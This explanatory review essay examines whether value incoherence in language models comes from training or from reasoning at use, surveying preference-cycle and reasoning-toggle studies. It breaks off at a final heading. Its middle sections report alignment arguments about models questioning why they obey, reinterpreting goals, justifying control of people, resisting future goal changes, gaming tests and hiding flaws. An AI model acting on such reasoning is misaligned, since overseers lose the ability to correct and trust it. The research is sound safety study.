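# Value incoherence in language models: does it come from training or from reasoning in use?

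## What value incoherence is, and what it means to say where it comes from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them for moral advice and as decision aids in hiring, law and medicine, and the models' answers often seem to express values. Value incoherence means that these answers don't fit together, as when a model prefers A to B in one question and B to A in a closely related one. Such reversals might come from training, which shapes a model before anyone uses it, or from the reasoning the model writes out when answering a particular question.

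Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, recorded a clear case of value incoherence. They showed gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, pairs of people in the path of a runaway car and asked which one to sacrifice. Over repeated trials, the model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. A consistent ranking would then have it sacrifice the athlete rather than the old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman. This cycle alone does not show whether the reversal arose in the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b writes before it answers or was already present from training.

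### Values and incoherence

A value in a language model is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or positions over others, which an observer infers from the model's choices and statements. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define it similarly, as a "latent and stable preference structure". Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure it by asking a model many questions on one topic, such as immigration, and having a second model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They take the average probability of each stance across the answers as the model's value on that topic. These definitions don't require the model to want anything. Chawla and colleagues say that by "preferences" they mean only that a model behaves as if it had them.

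Value incoherence consists of choices or statements that no single set of values would produce together. The model's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman are a clear example. If a chooser's preferences come from one ranking, an observer can give each option x a number u(x) so that the chooser prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). The model's three choices would need u(athlete) > u(executive) > u(old woman) > u(athlete), and no numbers satisfy that. Economists often illustrate the cost of such preferences with the money pump, in which a trader with cyclical preferences pays a little for each swap around the circle and ends up holding the original item with less money.

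Incoherence and bad values are separate faults. A model that always preferred more suffering to less would have bad but coherent values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that trust in another agent requires its values to be reasonable, meaning that they fall within the range a pluralistic society can accept, and coherent, meaning that its choice in one situation helps an observer predict its choice in the next. An agent with incoherent values could choose acceptably in every case examined so far and still give no basis for predicting its next choice.

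A changed answer counts as incoherence only if the difference between the questions gives no good reason for the change. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) draw this line in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They thought models might reasonably rank moral principles differently for severe and mild violations, and left that question to moral experts. They saw no defence for rankings that changed because two options had swapped places on the page. Many cases fall between these two, and whether to call them incoherent depends on the researcher's moral judgment.

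### How a model comes to give an answer

A model's weights are the numbers that hold everything it has learned. Training sets them, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing by people who disagree about almost everything. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers. Next, in preference optimization, developers use compared pairs of answers, or ratings, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some methods do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Developers save copies of the weights,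 called checkpoints, during training. These let researchers question the same model at different points in its training.

Inference time, also called deployment time when the model is in real use, is when a trained model processes an input and answers. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a character) that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the procedure always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings the same prompt can produce different answers. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and users or developers can often turn this off.

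### Five forms of incoherence

In its simplest form, value incoherence means that a model gives different answers to the same prompt on different runs. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Across three identical runs, the models gave inconsistent answers in 4 to 13% of cases. Zhang and colleagues found much more variation, even at a low temperature. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered over half of the queries inconsistently across five runs, but the task was to predict which emoji belongs to a tweet, which is a weak stand-in for a value. Some of the variation in these studies could also reflect indifference rather than incoherence, since a chooser with no preference between two options may pick either.

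A model is incoherent between wordings when its answer changes because a question is presented differently, even though the substance is the same. In the Reddit study, trivial edits such as altering the weather flipped 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than repeating the same prompt would. Retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Some of those flips may be legitimate, because a first-person confession and a neutral report can carry different social information even when the events match. It is harder to justify the result in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), where moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

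Researchers disagree about whether such a flip reveals anything about values. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing the question changed the decision even though the physical action stayed the same. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that this bias does not come from shifts in moral judgment. If so, a model could have a stable moral leaning and still consistently favour one answer position. Its answers would contradict each other, but the fix would be to change the format of the question.

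Incoherence between related choices takes the form of the athlete's cycle, which researchers call intransitivity. Chawla and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the cycles they found in seven models. They simulated how often cycles would appear if each model had one ranking but applied it noisily, and the real data contained significantly more. The excess remained when they held the wording and the order of options fixed. However, the same models also produced cycles in a control task that compared the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to have placed Denver near the top of the list on some occasions and near the bottom on others. A cycle can therefore reflect muddled knowledge as well as conflicting values, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from moral cycles alone.

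One form of value incoherence is a gap between stated values and actions, which people call hypocrisy in each other. The evidence for it in models is mostly modest. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' self-reported values did not predict their later judgments, but judging a written scenario is still different from taking an action with consequences.

Finally, a model may express one set of values at the start of a long session and another after many exchanges, even though its weights normally stay fixed during the session. Some writers call this value drift, but Bhatia and colleagues use the term for changes in expressed values during training, when the weights do change.

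### What fixed weights can do without reasoning

In principle, a single set of weights can produce all five forms without any reasoning. Runs on the same input can disagree if the temperature is above zero. The other forms can arise whenever two inputs differ, because training to predict text does not force a model's answers to different inputs to agree. This includes drift over a session, since each new exchange lengthens the input to which the unchanged weights respond.

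Wasson and colleagues directly demonstrated incoherence across wordings and related choices. They took seven moral principles, including physical care, loyalty and sanctity, and described a violation of each in one sentence. Five models then judged which of two violations was worse, for all 21 possible pairs, at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation. This gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers disabled reasoning and, instead of sampling answers, read the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, so neither deliberation nor chance could affect the choices. A set passed the basic test if a single ranking of the seven principles matched the model's more probable choice in every pair.

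Of the 60 sets, 24 fitted no single ranking. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one block, Grok judged physical harm the worst of the seven violations before the swap and the second least bad after it. These are serious failures, but the models were not choosing at random. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking of seven items about once in 400 attempts, while the models produced one in 36 of the 60 sets.

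Averaging hid most of the inconsistency. When the researchers pooled each model's choices over all twelve of its sets, four of the five models showed a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. A measure of values that averages over many prompts, like that of Bhatia and colleagues, can therefore show a stable value even when the separate answers have no common order.

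Conversely, coherent rankings can combine to produce a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues explain cycles this way. Suppose a model draws on the ranking x, y, z a third of the time, on y, z, x another third, and on z, x, y the rest. It will choose x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. These majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is coherent, a result long known in voting theory. On their account, pretraining on millions of authors and later training on many annotators leave several such rankings in the weights. In their tests, a mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, although they concede that no independent evidence yet confirms the rankings they inferred. Wasson and colleagues also tested for mixtures, and only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of consistent rankings exactly.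 Both findings can be true, because they concern different models and because a mixture may be a better approximation than a single ranking without fitting exactly.

Models are much more consistent in some kinds of choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models that answered economic questions with a single token scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity over sets of three options. The difference from the moral results is real but smaller than it looks, because seven items contain 35 sets of three and a single cycle rules out a consistent ranking. At a score of 0.957, seven items would contain one or two cycles on average. The models in the economic study also favoured the option in one position when the options were nearly identical.

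### What counts as a source

Since weights alone can produce incoherence, one might conclude that training is the source and reasoning a bystander. That would be too quick. Reasoning could add to the incoherence, reduce it or replace it with another kind. The deeper difficulty is that no answer comes from weights alone or from reasoning alone. Write x for the prompt, r for a passage of reasoning and y for the answer. The probability of an answer is then

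p(y given x) = the sum over all r of p(r given x) × p(y given x and r).

The weights determine both factors on the right, which are how likely the model is to write a given piece of reasoning and how it answers after writing it. Developers also train models to reason, largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Training therefore contributes even to a contradiction that first appears in the written reasoning.

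"Source" therefore has to be defined by comparison. Reasoning is a source of incoherence to the extent that varying the reasoning changes incoherence while the weights stay fixed. Training is a source to the extent that varying the weights changes incoherence while the use of reasoning stays fixed. For example, suppose a researcher measures the share of incoherent answers for two sets of weights, A and B, each with reasoning off and on.

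| Invented figures | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 40% | 25% |
| Weights B | 20% | 22% |

Starting from the 40% in the top left, turning reasoning on removes 15 points, and replacing A with B removes 20. If the two effects simply added up, weights B with reasoning on would show 40 − 15 − 20 = 5% incoherence, but the researcher observes 22%. The 17-point difference is an interaction, which can't be assigned to either source alone. Reasoning lowers incoherence by 15 points with weights A but raises it by 2 with weights B. Similarly, changing the weights from A to B lowers incoherence by 20 points with reasoning off but by only 3 with reasoning on. A statement such as "most of the incoherence comes from training" therefore has no single truth value here. The size of the interaction also depends on how the effects are expected to combine. If each change were expected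 to cut incoherence by a constant proportion, the prediction would be 12.5%, leaving a smaller gap of 9.5 points.

Real models can behave like this. The ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues improves one option step by step and checks whether a model's preference for it ever falls. In this test, reasoning made some models more coherent and others less.

The prompt is a third factor, and it is easy to change by accident. When Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on, they also added an instruction to take time, which may explain part of any difference between the two conditions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rearranged the instructions around a dispute without adding any moral evidence, and verdicts matched across the structured versions of the task only 67.6% of the time. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues treat weights, prompt and reasoning as three separate factors. Weights are better compared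 using two checkpoints from a single training run than two models from different companies, which also differ in size, data and method.

### Why the answer matters

Where incoherence comes from affects where a developer should look for it. If it depends mainly on the weights, a test at the end of training will catch most of it, and the result should carry over to many uses of the model. If it depends on reasoning, such a test can mislead unless it uses the same reasoning settings and kinds of prompt that customers will use. A large interaction between training and reasoning makes testing harder still, because testing each separately will not predict their combined effect. In the invented example, a developer who knew only three of the four cells would have expected 5% incoherence in the fourth and shipped a model with more than four times as much.

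Zhang and colleagues propose choosing a repair based on where the incoherence comes from. If a model's values respond to a changed prompt or added reasoning, they would use those, and otherwise they would update the weights. Retraining costs more and may disrupt other behaviour, but a fix in the prompt is lost when a user replaces the prompt.

The same caution applies to published results. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning disabled, because they could not extract the token probabilities after deliberation, and they leave open whether deliberation would make the choices more transitive. Their 24 failures out of 60 show how those weights respond to those prompts without deliberation, and the figure could be lower or higher with reasoning turned on.

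## What theories predict about training and about reflection in use

Theories about how models acquire values make conflicting predictions about how deliberation would affect a model's choices. Some predict that thinking about its values makes a model's values more consistent, while others predict that it uncovers conflicts left by training or brings out different values altogether. Most of these arguments come from researchers worried that more capable future systems could have harmful goals, which may be perfectly coherent. Their arguments are still relevant to the source of incoherence because they attribute changes in values either to training or to value reflection, the reasoning in which a model examines its own values or goals and may revise them.

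### Simpler values, from training or from thought

A newly trained model may have many narrow values, such as obedience, brevity and kindness, but no rule for cases where they conflict. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, argues that simpler and broader values may replace them, with the old values surviving only as special cases of the new ones. His clearest human example is a utilitarian, who starts with ordinary intuitions about honesty, fairness and harm and comes to treat them all as ways of increasing welfare.

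How far systematization goes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. Utilitarians give up many intuitions for a simple principle, most people give up fewer, and hardly anyone feels a need to systematize their taste in food. The result can be good or bad, but either way it would probably be more coherent than the values it replaced. A model that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. A model that valued emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people.

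Ngo attributes value systematization to both training and reflection. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, tends to favour simple solutions. He compares systematization to grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data becomes much better at new examples after further training. A model could also reason about how to trade off its goals in an unfamiliar situation, and later training could write its conclusions into the weights. He also suggests that new kinds of input might trigger systematization, so it might not happen until after the model's release. He compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning it. But if the weights stayed fixed, the new values would last only as long as the reasoning remained in the model's input.

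Commenters disagreed about whether values would change the same way in training and in reflection. One accepted Ngo's account for training but not for self-reflection, because a model able to modify itself might follow idiosyncratic considerations without the guardrails that humans have. Another commenter replied that human values do seem to change under reflection in the way Ngo describes, and asked why AI should differ.

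Another commenter doubted that a mind would rewrite its values. If it valued X, Y and Z, and W neatly summarized them, it could use W as a shortcut while still caring about X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values often don't determine what to do. Rules against lying and causing harm, for example, don't determine which should take priority when they conflict, or what counts as a lie. He expects a capable mind to notice such gaps and fill them. The commenter answered that people do act in these conflicts, as if they were adding two scores, u₁ + u₂, and choosing the action with the highest total. Someone who chose this way would be coherent without having simplified their values.

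Another suggestion was that a mind could resolve conflicts by adding exceptions, much as a chess expert's rules become more detailed with experience. This leads to a different prediction from Ngo's. A list of exceptions would make the model consistent only on cases it has already worked through, while a general principle should also carry over to new ones.

Ngo's account would lose support if predicting a model's choices took as many separate rules late in training as early on, and if reflection produced only more exceptions. A defender could still say that conservatism had outweighed simplicity, so the prediction is firm only if researchers can measure conservatism independently. Ngo says they can't yet do this well, and he accepts that the idea is very speculative.

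### Why hard tasks might lead a model to question its goals

Alignment researcher James Lucassen distinguishes two ways a model can be aligned with its developers' intentions. Reflective alignment would survive no matter how much the model reflected on its values. Unreflective alignment holds only while the model does not reconsider its values too deeply. Current methods mostly aim for the unreflective kind. When people say that preference optimization made GPT-3 better aligned, they mean that it behaves well more often and that users must try harder to make it misbehave. They make no claim about what it would value after prolonged reflection. Lucassen considers unreflective alignment the more promising goal, provided developers can keep the model away from certain lines of thought.

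Hard tasks make that difficult. A long task breaks into subgoals, and some turn out to be dead ends. A model that never abandoned an approach would get stuck on the first bad one, but constant reconsidering would also leave it with little progress, so it has to learn when to step back, which means dropping a subgoal and returning to the purpose behind it. Lucassen expects this skill to generalize widely, because almost every kind of task gives practice in it. The ideal rule is to step back exactly when doing so would change the plan. By definition, an unreflectively aligned model would change its plan if it examined why it follows instructions, so if it had learned this rule perfectly, it would examine this.

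No real model could follow the rule perfectly, because the only way to find out whether reconsidering would change a plan is to reconsider it. The model would have to rely on cues such as repeated failure. Lucassen himself offers people as a counterexample, since they readily abandon a bad approach to a small problem but can spend years on a career without asking whether it serves their goals. One commenter replied that life plans rarely fail outright, whereas difficult research fails constantly, so researchers have to keep returning to their higher goals. Lucassen agreed that this weakened his counterexample.

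He also warns that the argument depends on four steps all holding: long tasks require stepping back, the skill generalizes, it extends to values, and reflection then disrupts good behaviour. If each step had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%.

For the last step, Lucassen imagines, but does not run, an experiment that gives GPT-4 a thousand dilemmas in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict, and asks it to reach a stable set of values. He expects GPT-4 would mostly refuse to choose. If it were forced to, he thinks its conclusions would depend on the relative strength of internal rules of thumb unlike human ones, and would surprise its developers.

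Seth Herd, who came to alignment from cognitive neuroscience, argues that a capable model might question its goals even when its work is going well. An agent that finishes a subgoal asks why it was pursuing it, and so works back to the user's request. It can then ask why it follows the user's requests at all. One objection is that an agent has no reason to question its highest goal, since an agent meant to fetch coffee won't get it fetched by deciding to want something else. Herd answers that the goals in a model's weights are imprecise, and a model that misunderstands its goal is less likely to achieve it. The model would therefore have a reason to clarify its goal, and in doing so it could end up reinterpreting it.

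A model that reasons about its goals can also end up considering situations that training did not cover, even when the prompt is familiar. While writing a product review, for example, it might reason about how its principles would apply if it had far more power. Principles that agree on ordinary requests can conflict in that situation. Harmlessness might seem to justify controlling people for their own safety, while helpfulness would mean doing as they ask. The model's answer depends on this reasoning as well as on the prompt.

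Reinforcement learning on long tasks should discourage some goal switching, because a model that switches goals midway fails the task. Herd argues that training will discourage switching only enough to make it rare during training, since after that there is little left to penalize. A stronger pressure in use might then overcome what the model learned. The model would also need some form of memory for a change of goal to outlast the session.

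In September 2025, Herd reported finding no experiment that directly investigated the effects of reasoning about goals. His own trial was one conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, in which he asked leading questions. The model could produce many of his arguments but needed substantial prodding to explore them in depth. That suggests it can follow this line of thought, but not that it would start it unprompted.

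Two observations would count against these arguments. The claim that stepping back spreads to values would look wrong if models handled long and frustrating tasks well without ever questioning the request. Reflection would be much less disruptive than Lucassen and Herd expect if models did question the request, at length and in unfamiliar hypothetical cases, and still made the same choices.

### When a trained motive loses its object

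While Lucassen and Herd begin with a model that behaves well, Alex Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from Redwood Research, begins with one that is motivated to score well in training and evaluations. Mallen calls this family of motives fitness-seeking. Current models already show signs of it, for example when they write code that passes particular tests without solving the problem, or play down flaws in their work.

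One such motive is the desire for reward, the score that training assigns to an answer. During training, the motive is coherent because each task has a score to pursue. In deployment, the developer may no longer be scoring answers or updating the weights. If the model then receives clear evidence that there is no reward, its motive no longer determines what it should do. Mallen thinks the model might act as if it were still in training, in case it is, or fall back on its other drives. It might also reflect on what to pursue, and the outcome could be very hard to predict.

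This last possibility makes the argument about reflection, and it is not obviously the most likely. Mallen writes that much of the risk comes from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. Such models would already have other motives that could guide their behavior instead.

Ngo had already noted that values tied to reward are poorly defined once training stops, but he argued that systematization would push the model towards values that apply in more situations, including values about outcomes in the world. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested that a model might care about reward only if its current task will be included in the training data. Such a model would not need a new goal. Ngo thought this condition was too messy to be stable, because the model's own actions might affect whether the task is included. A model with strong evidence that it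 was not in training would also have to work out what reward would mean in a situation it considered almost impossible. He compared this to asking a person in a surreal dream what they would do if it were all real.

The argument is also weaker if developers keep using deployed conversations for training, since reward would then still exist. Where there is no reward, researchers could test Mallen's prediction by giving a reward-seeking model convincing evidence of this and running it many times. If the model consistently behaved as though someone were still grading it, or consistently returned to being helpful, that would count against the prediction. Wide variation between runs would fit the prediction, but it would also fit the hot mess hypothesis, which says that capable models' failures look more like random variation than pursuit of a wrong goal. Mallen also worries that one instance's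 new goal could spread to others, but that depends on shared memory or communication as well as reflection.

### One model, many characters

The discussion so far has treated the model as a single agent with its own values. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, instead proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because it has to predict text written by and about people. Later training draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is new, and they list Shanahan and colleagues (2023) among those who discussed it earlier.

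In its strictest form, this view treats training as evidence about who is speaking. When a training example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, the probability of each character c changes according to Bayes' rule:

P(c given x and y) is proportional to P(c) × P(y given x and c).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model initially assigns 90% probability to a competent and ethical Assistant and 10% to a malicious one. The ethical character would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious character rises to about 85%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might write it equally often, and the probability would stay at 10%.

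This matches a pattern in experiments that Marks and colleagues review. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests later expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues still think the strict form of the view is probably too strong for the evidence as a whole.

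If a model holds many characters, its expressed values can change when the context brings out a different one. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. Emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant end, and their behaviour changed accordingly. The direction was present before the models were trained as assistants. Chen and colleagues found internal patterns for traits such as sycophancy. Training data, instructions and examples in a prompt could all strengthen or weaken these patterns. Where this holds, training and context work through the same mechanism, and the question about the source of incoherence becomes how far each can move the model.

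A model can also contradict itself without changing character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, then answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, but also that it answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions. They compare the result to an actor given inconsistent directions. The forum essay *llms roleplay characters* blames such inconsistency on every major AI company except Anthropic, claiming that they put almost no effort into making the Assistant a coherent character. That is an opinion about the companies' priorities, but if it is right, a model could stay in character and still be incoherent.

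The idea of many characters fits well with the several latent rankings that Chawla and colleagues used to explain cycles. It fits less well with the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found, since it is hard to see why listing one moral violation before another would bring out a different character. Marks and colleagues attribute some strange mistakes to the underlying model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. That is plausible for miscounted letters, but if every consistent answer reveals the character and every inconsistent one is a faulty portrayal, no answer could count against the view. A better test would track the internal patterns alongside the answers. If a model's values repeatedly reversed while those patterns stayed the same, a change of character could not explain the reversals.

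Some preferences may also not belong only to the character. In one experiment, a user's message described a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and one it disliked. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one example, the model gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The bias appeared across many versions of the experiment, while the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Later training had so affected text outside the Assistant's replies, but Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle how much of the model's behavior the character explains.

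### Reflection as repair

Reflection can remove incoherence as well as expose it. Lucassen illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would save several people but kill one. One intuition forbids causing harm, and another forbids allowing it. Reflection might replace both with a principle that treats causing and allowing harm alike and permits diverting the trolley. The result is more coherent, whether or not the developers would endorse it. Much of what Lucassen and Herd fear is therefore that reflection will make a model's values coherent but unwelcome.

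Herd also considers whether a model might settle its priorities through reflection and then protect them from further change. In a conversation with him, Claude Opus 4.1 raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. He doubts that models would stabilize good values this way by default, but thinks developers might be able to encourage them to.

However, a model may repair the same conflict differently in separate sessions. It might resolve a conflict between honesty and kindness in favour of honesty in one session and kindness in another. Each session could be coherent while the model contradicted itself between sessions. Reasoning could then reduce incoherence within sessions and increase it between them, and an experiment that measured only one of these effects would miss the other. Training a single repair into the weights could avoid this inconsistency, because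 every later session would start from that repair.

Most of these authors did not have such experiments in mind, but their arguments can be extended to predict what would happen if researchers varied reasoning and training:

| View | Reasoning switched on | Reasoning lengthened | Different training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value systematization | Choices in new situations become more consistent | Values become simpler, within the limits of conservatism | Stronger pressure towards simplicity makes values more coherent even without reasoning |
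| Unreflective alignment | Little changes until the model asks why it follows instructions | The model has more chances to ask, especially after failures | More practice at long tasks makes the question more likely |
| Herd's argument | Trained principles conflict if the model considers unfamiliar cases | More conflicts appear, though the model may eventually settle them | Training on a wider range of cases leaves fewer conflicts |
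| Fitness-seeking | Little changes while the model thinks reward is possible | Behaviour varies between runs if the model concludes there is no reward | Better scoring in training makes the motive less likely to form |
| Character selection | The effect depends on which character the reasoning brings out | The model may settle into the Assistant or drift away from it | The default character changes, with or without reasoning |

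## The same model tested with reasoning off and on

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the influential claim that language models' values become more coherent as the models grow. Their evidence came from models that answered without reasoning, choosing between pairs of outcomes by replying with a single letter. Later researchers challenged the result and tested whether reasoning changes it by giving one model the same choices with reasoning off and then on. Because the weights stay the same, any reliable difference must come from how the researchers ran the model.

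### Fitting values to choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times, showed the options in both orders, and combined the answers into one probability for each pair.

They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which lets its utility fluctuate from one choice to the next. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

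P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average get 50% each. If the averages differ by exactly the amount under the fraction line, the better outcome gets 84%. When numbers fitted to some pairs also predict the choices on other pairs, the choices share a common order.

The predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or put long software engineering logs before the questions.

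However, the method can understate incoherence. The outcomes differ so much in importance that even a fairly noisy ranking would rarely produce a cycle. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models choose a favourite letter to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie, and that larger models do so less often. This is plausible for closely matched options, but less convincing for the moral principles that Wasson and colleagues tested, where the order of the options usually mattered.

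*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of scale on 20 models, most of them newer, and required each model to answer the question or start the work task it picked. For questions, cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding six models that strongly favoured the option in one position. For work tasks, the same kind of exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle caused by position bias is still incoherent. As with the yes-no bias, though, the values behind such answers may still be stable.

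In their study, the six least capable models all ran without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or had an adaptive setting, so comparing weak models with strong ones also largely meant comparing reasoning off with reasoning on. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of capability requires testing the same model in both settings.

### Improving an option one step at a time

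Ajayi and colleagues did this with a new test because they also thought that a fitted utility function proved little. They cite a philosophical argument that it is easy to find numbers that represent a fixed set of choices. This objection goes too far against Mazeika and colleagues, since no ranking fits cyclical choices and their fitted numbers were tested on choices left out of the fit. But those choices involved the same 500 outcomes, so a good fit doesn't show how a model would treat a slightly better version of an outcome it has already ranked.

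Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming what they call a seven-step ladder. In their example, the fourth step is the original outcome, in which a person is happy for ten minutes. The first step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the seventh is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

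Human reviewers marked 35 of the 146 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked all 146, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed two other tests and whose intended order it recovered. To pass one of those tests, a ladder had to change only the intended property at each step. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it, but the researchers also accepted 115 with inconclusive results. Some apparent incoherence could therefore come from steps that hardly differ or that change more than one property.

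Each step then competed against 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, such as saving one alligator from death. The model made every choice 20 times, ten in each order. This gives a series of seven win rates for each alternative, from p₁ for the worst step to p₇ for the best. A series passes the test if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

For example, the series 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes. It would fail if the fifth value were 0.45, even though the drop from the fourth value would be only one answer in 20. Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 series that pass.

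GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, failed when human happiness competed with the alligator. Its chance of choosing the happiness fell from the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh. But when models compared two steps directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so misunderstanding which step was better can't explain most of the failures.

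A fall in the win rate creates a preference cycle only if it crosses 50%, although Ajayi and colleagues describe such failures as cycles. Suppose the fourth step beats the alligator 60% of the time and the fifth only 40%. The model then prefers the fourth step to the alligator, the alligator to the fifth step, and the fifth step to the fourth. If the win rates were 95% and 90%, it would prefer both steps to the alligator and there would be no cycle. Strict monotonicity is therefore more demanding than transitivity, so a monotonicity score of 60% does not mean that 40% of the series contain cycles.

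Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5% across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Still, 77.2% of series showed a statistically significant upward trend, so the models usually responded to the improvements in the right direction, though not at every step.

These scores did not consistently rise with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the larger Standard, whether reasoning was on or off. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this directly. Their scores also don't refute the earlier result about cycles, since a model could rank very different outcomes reliably and still rank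 outcomes that differ only slightly inconsistently.

### What changed when the models reasoned

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning off and on. The last two columns show how many series had a significant upward trend.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, off | Strict monotonicity, on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
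| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Strict monotonicity rose in five models and fell in one, but all the large gains were in the GPT-5.4 family. The other three models lost about 0.9 percentage points on average, so the study supports a large benefit in one developer's models and no consistent benefit in the others.

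All six models failed at least 20% of their series with reasoning off, so this incoherence does not depend on written reasoning. Turning reasoning on narrowed the range of their scores from 54 points to 22. Reasoning therefore affected some models differently from others, which is an interaction of the kind described earlier.

Turning reasoning on also added an instruction to take time and changed the limits on output length. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models could produce only 150 or 200 tokens, while the other models could produce 3,000. If those limits covered the reasoning, they might have cut off some deliberations before an answer appeared. The researchers excluded answers they could not read, so the results for the GPT-5.4 models, which had the largest gains, might be missing the hardest choices.

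### Passing with a flat series

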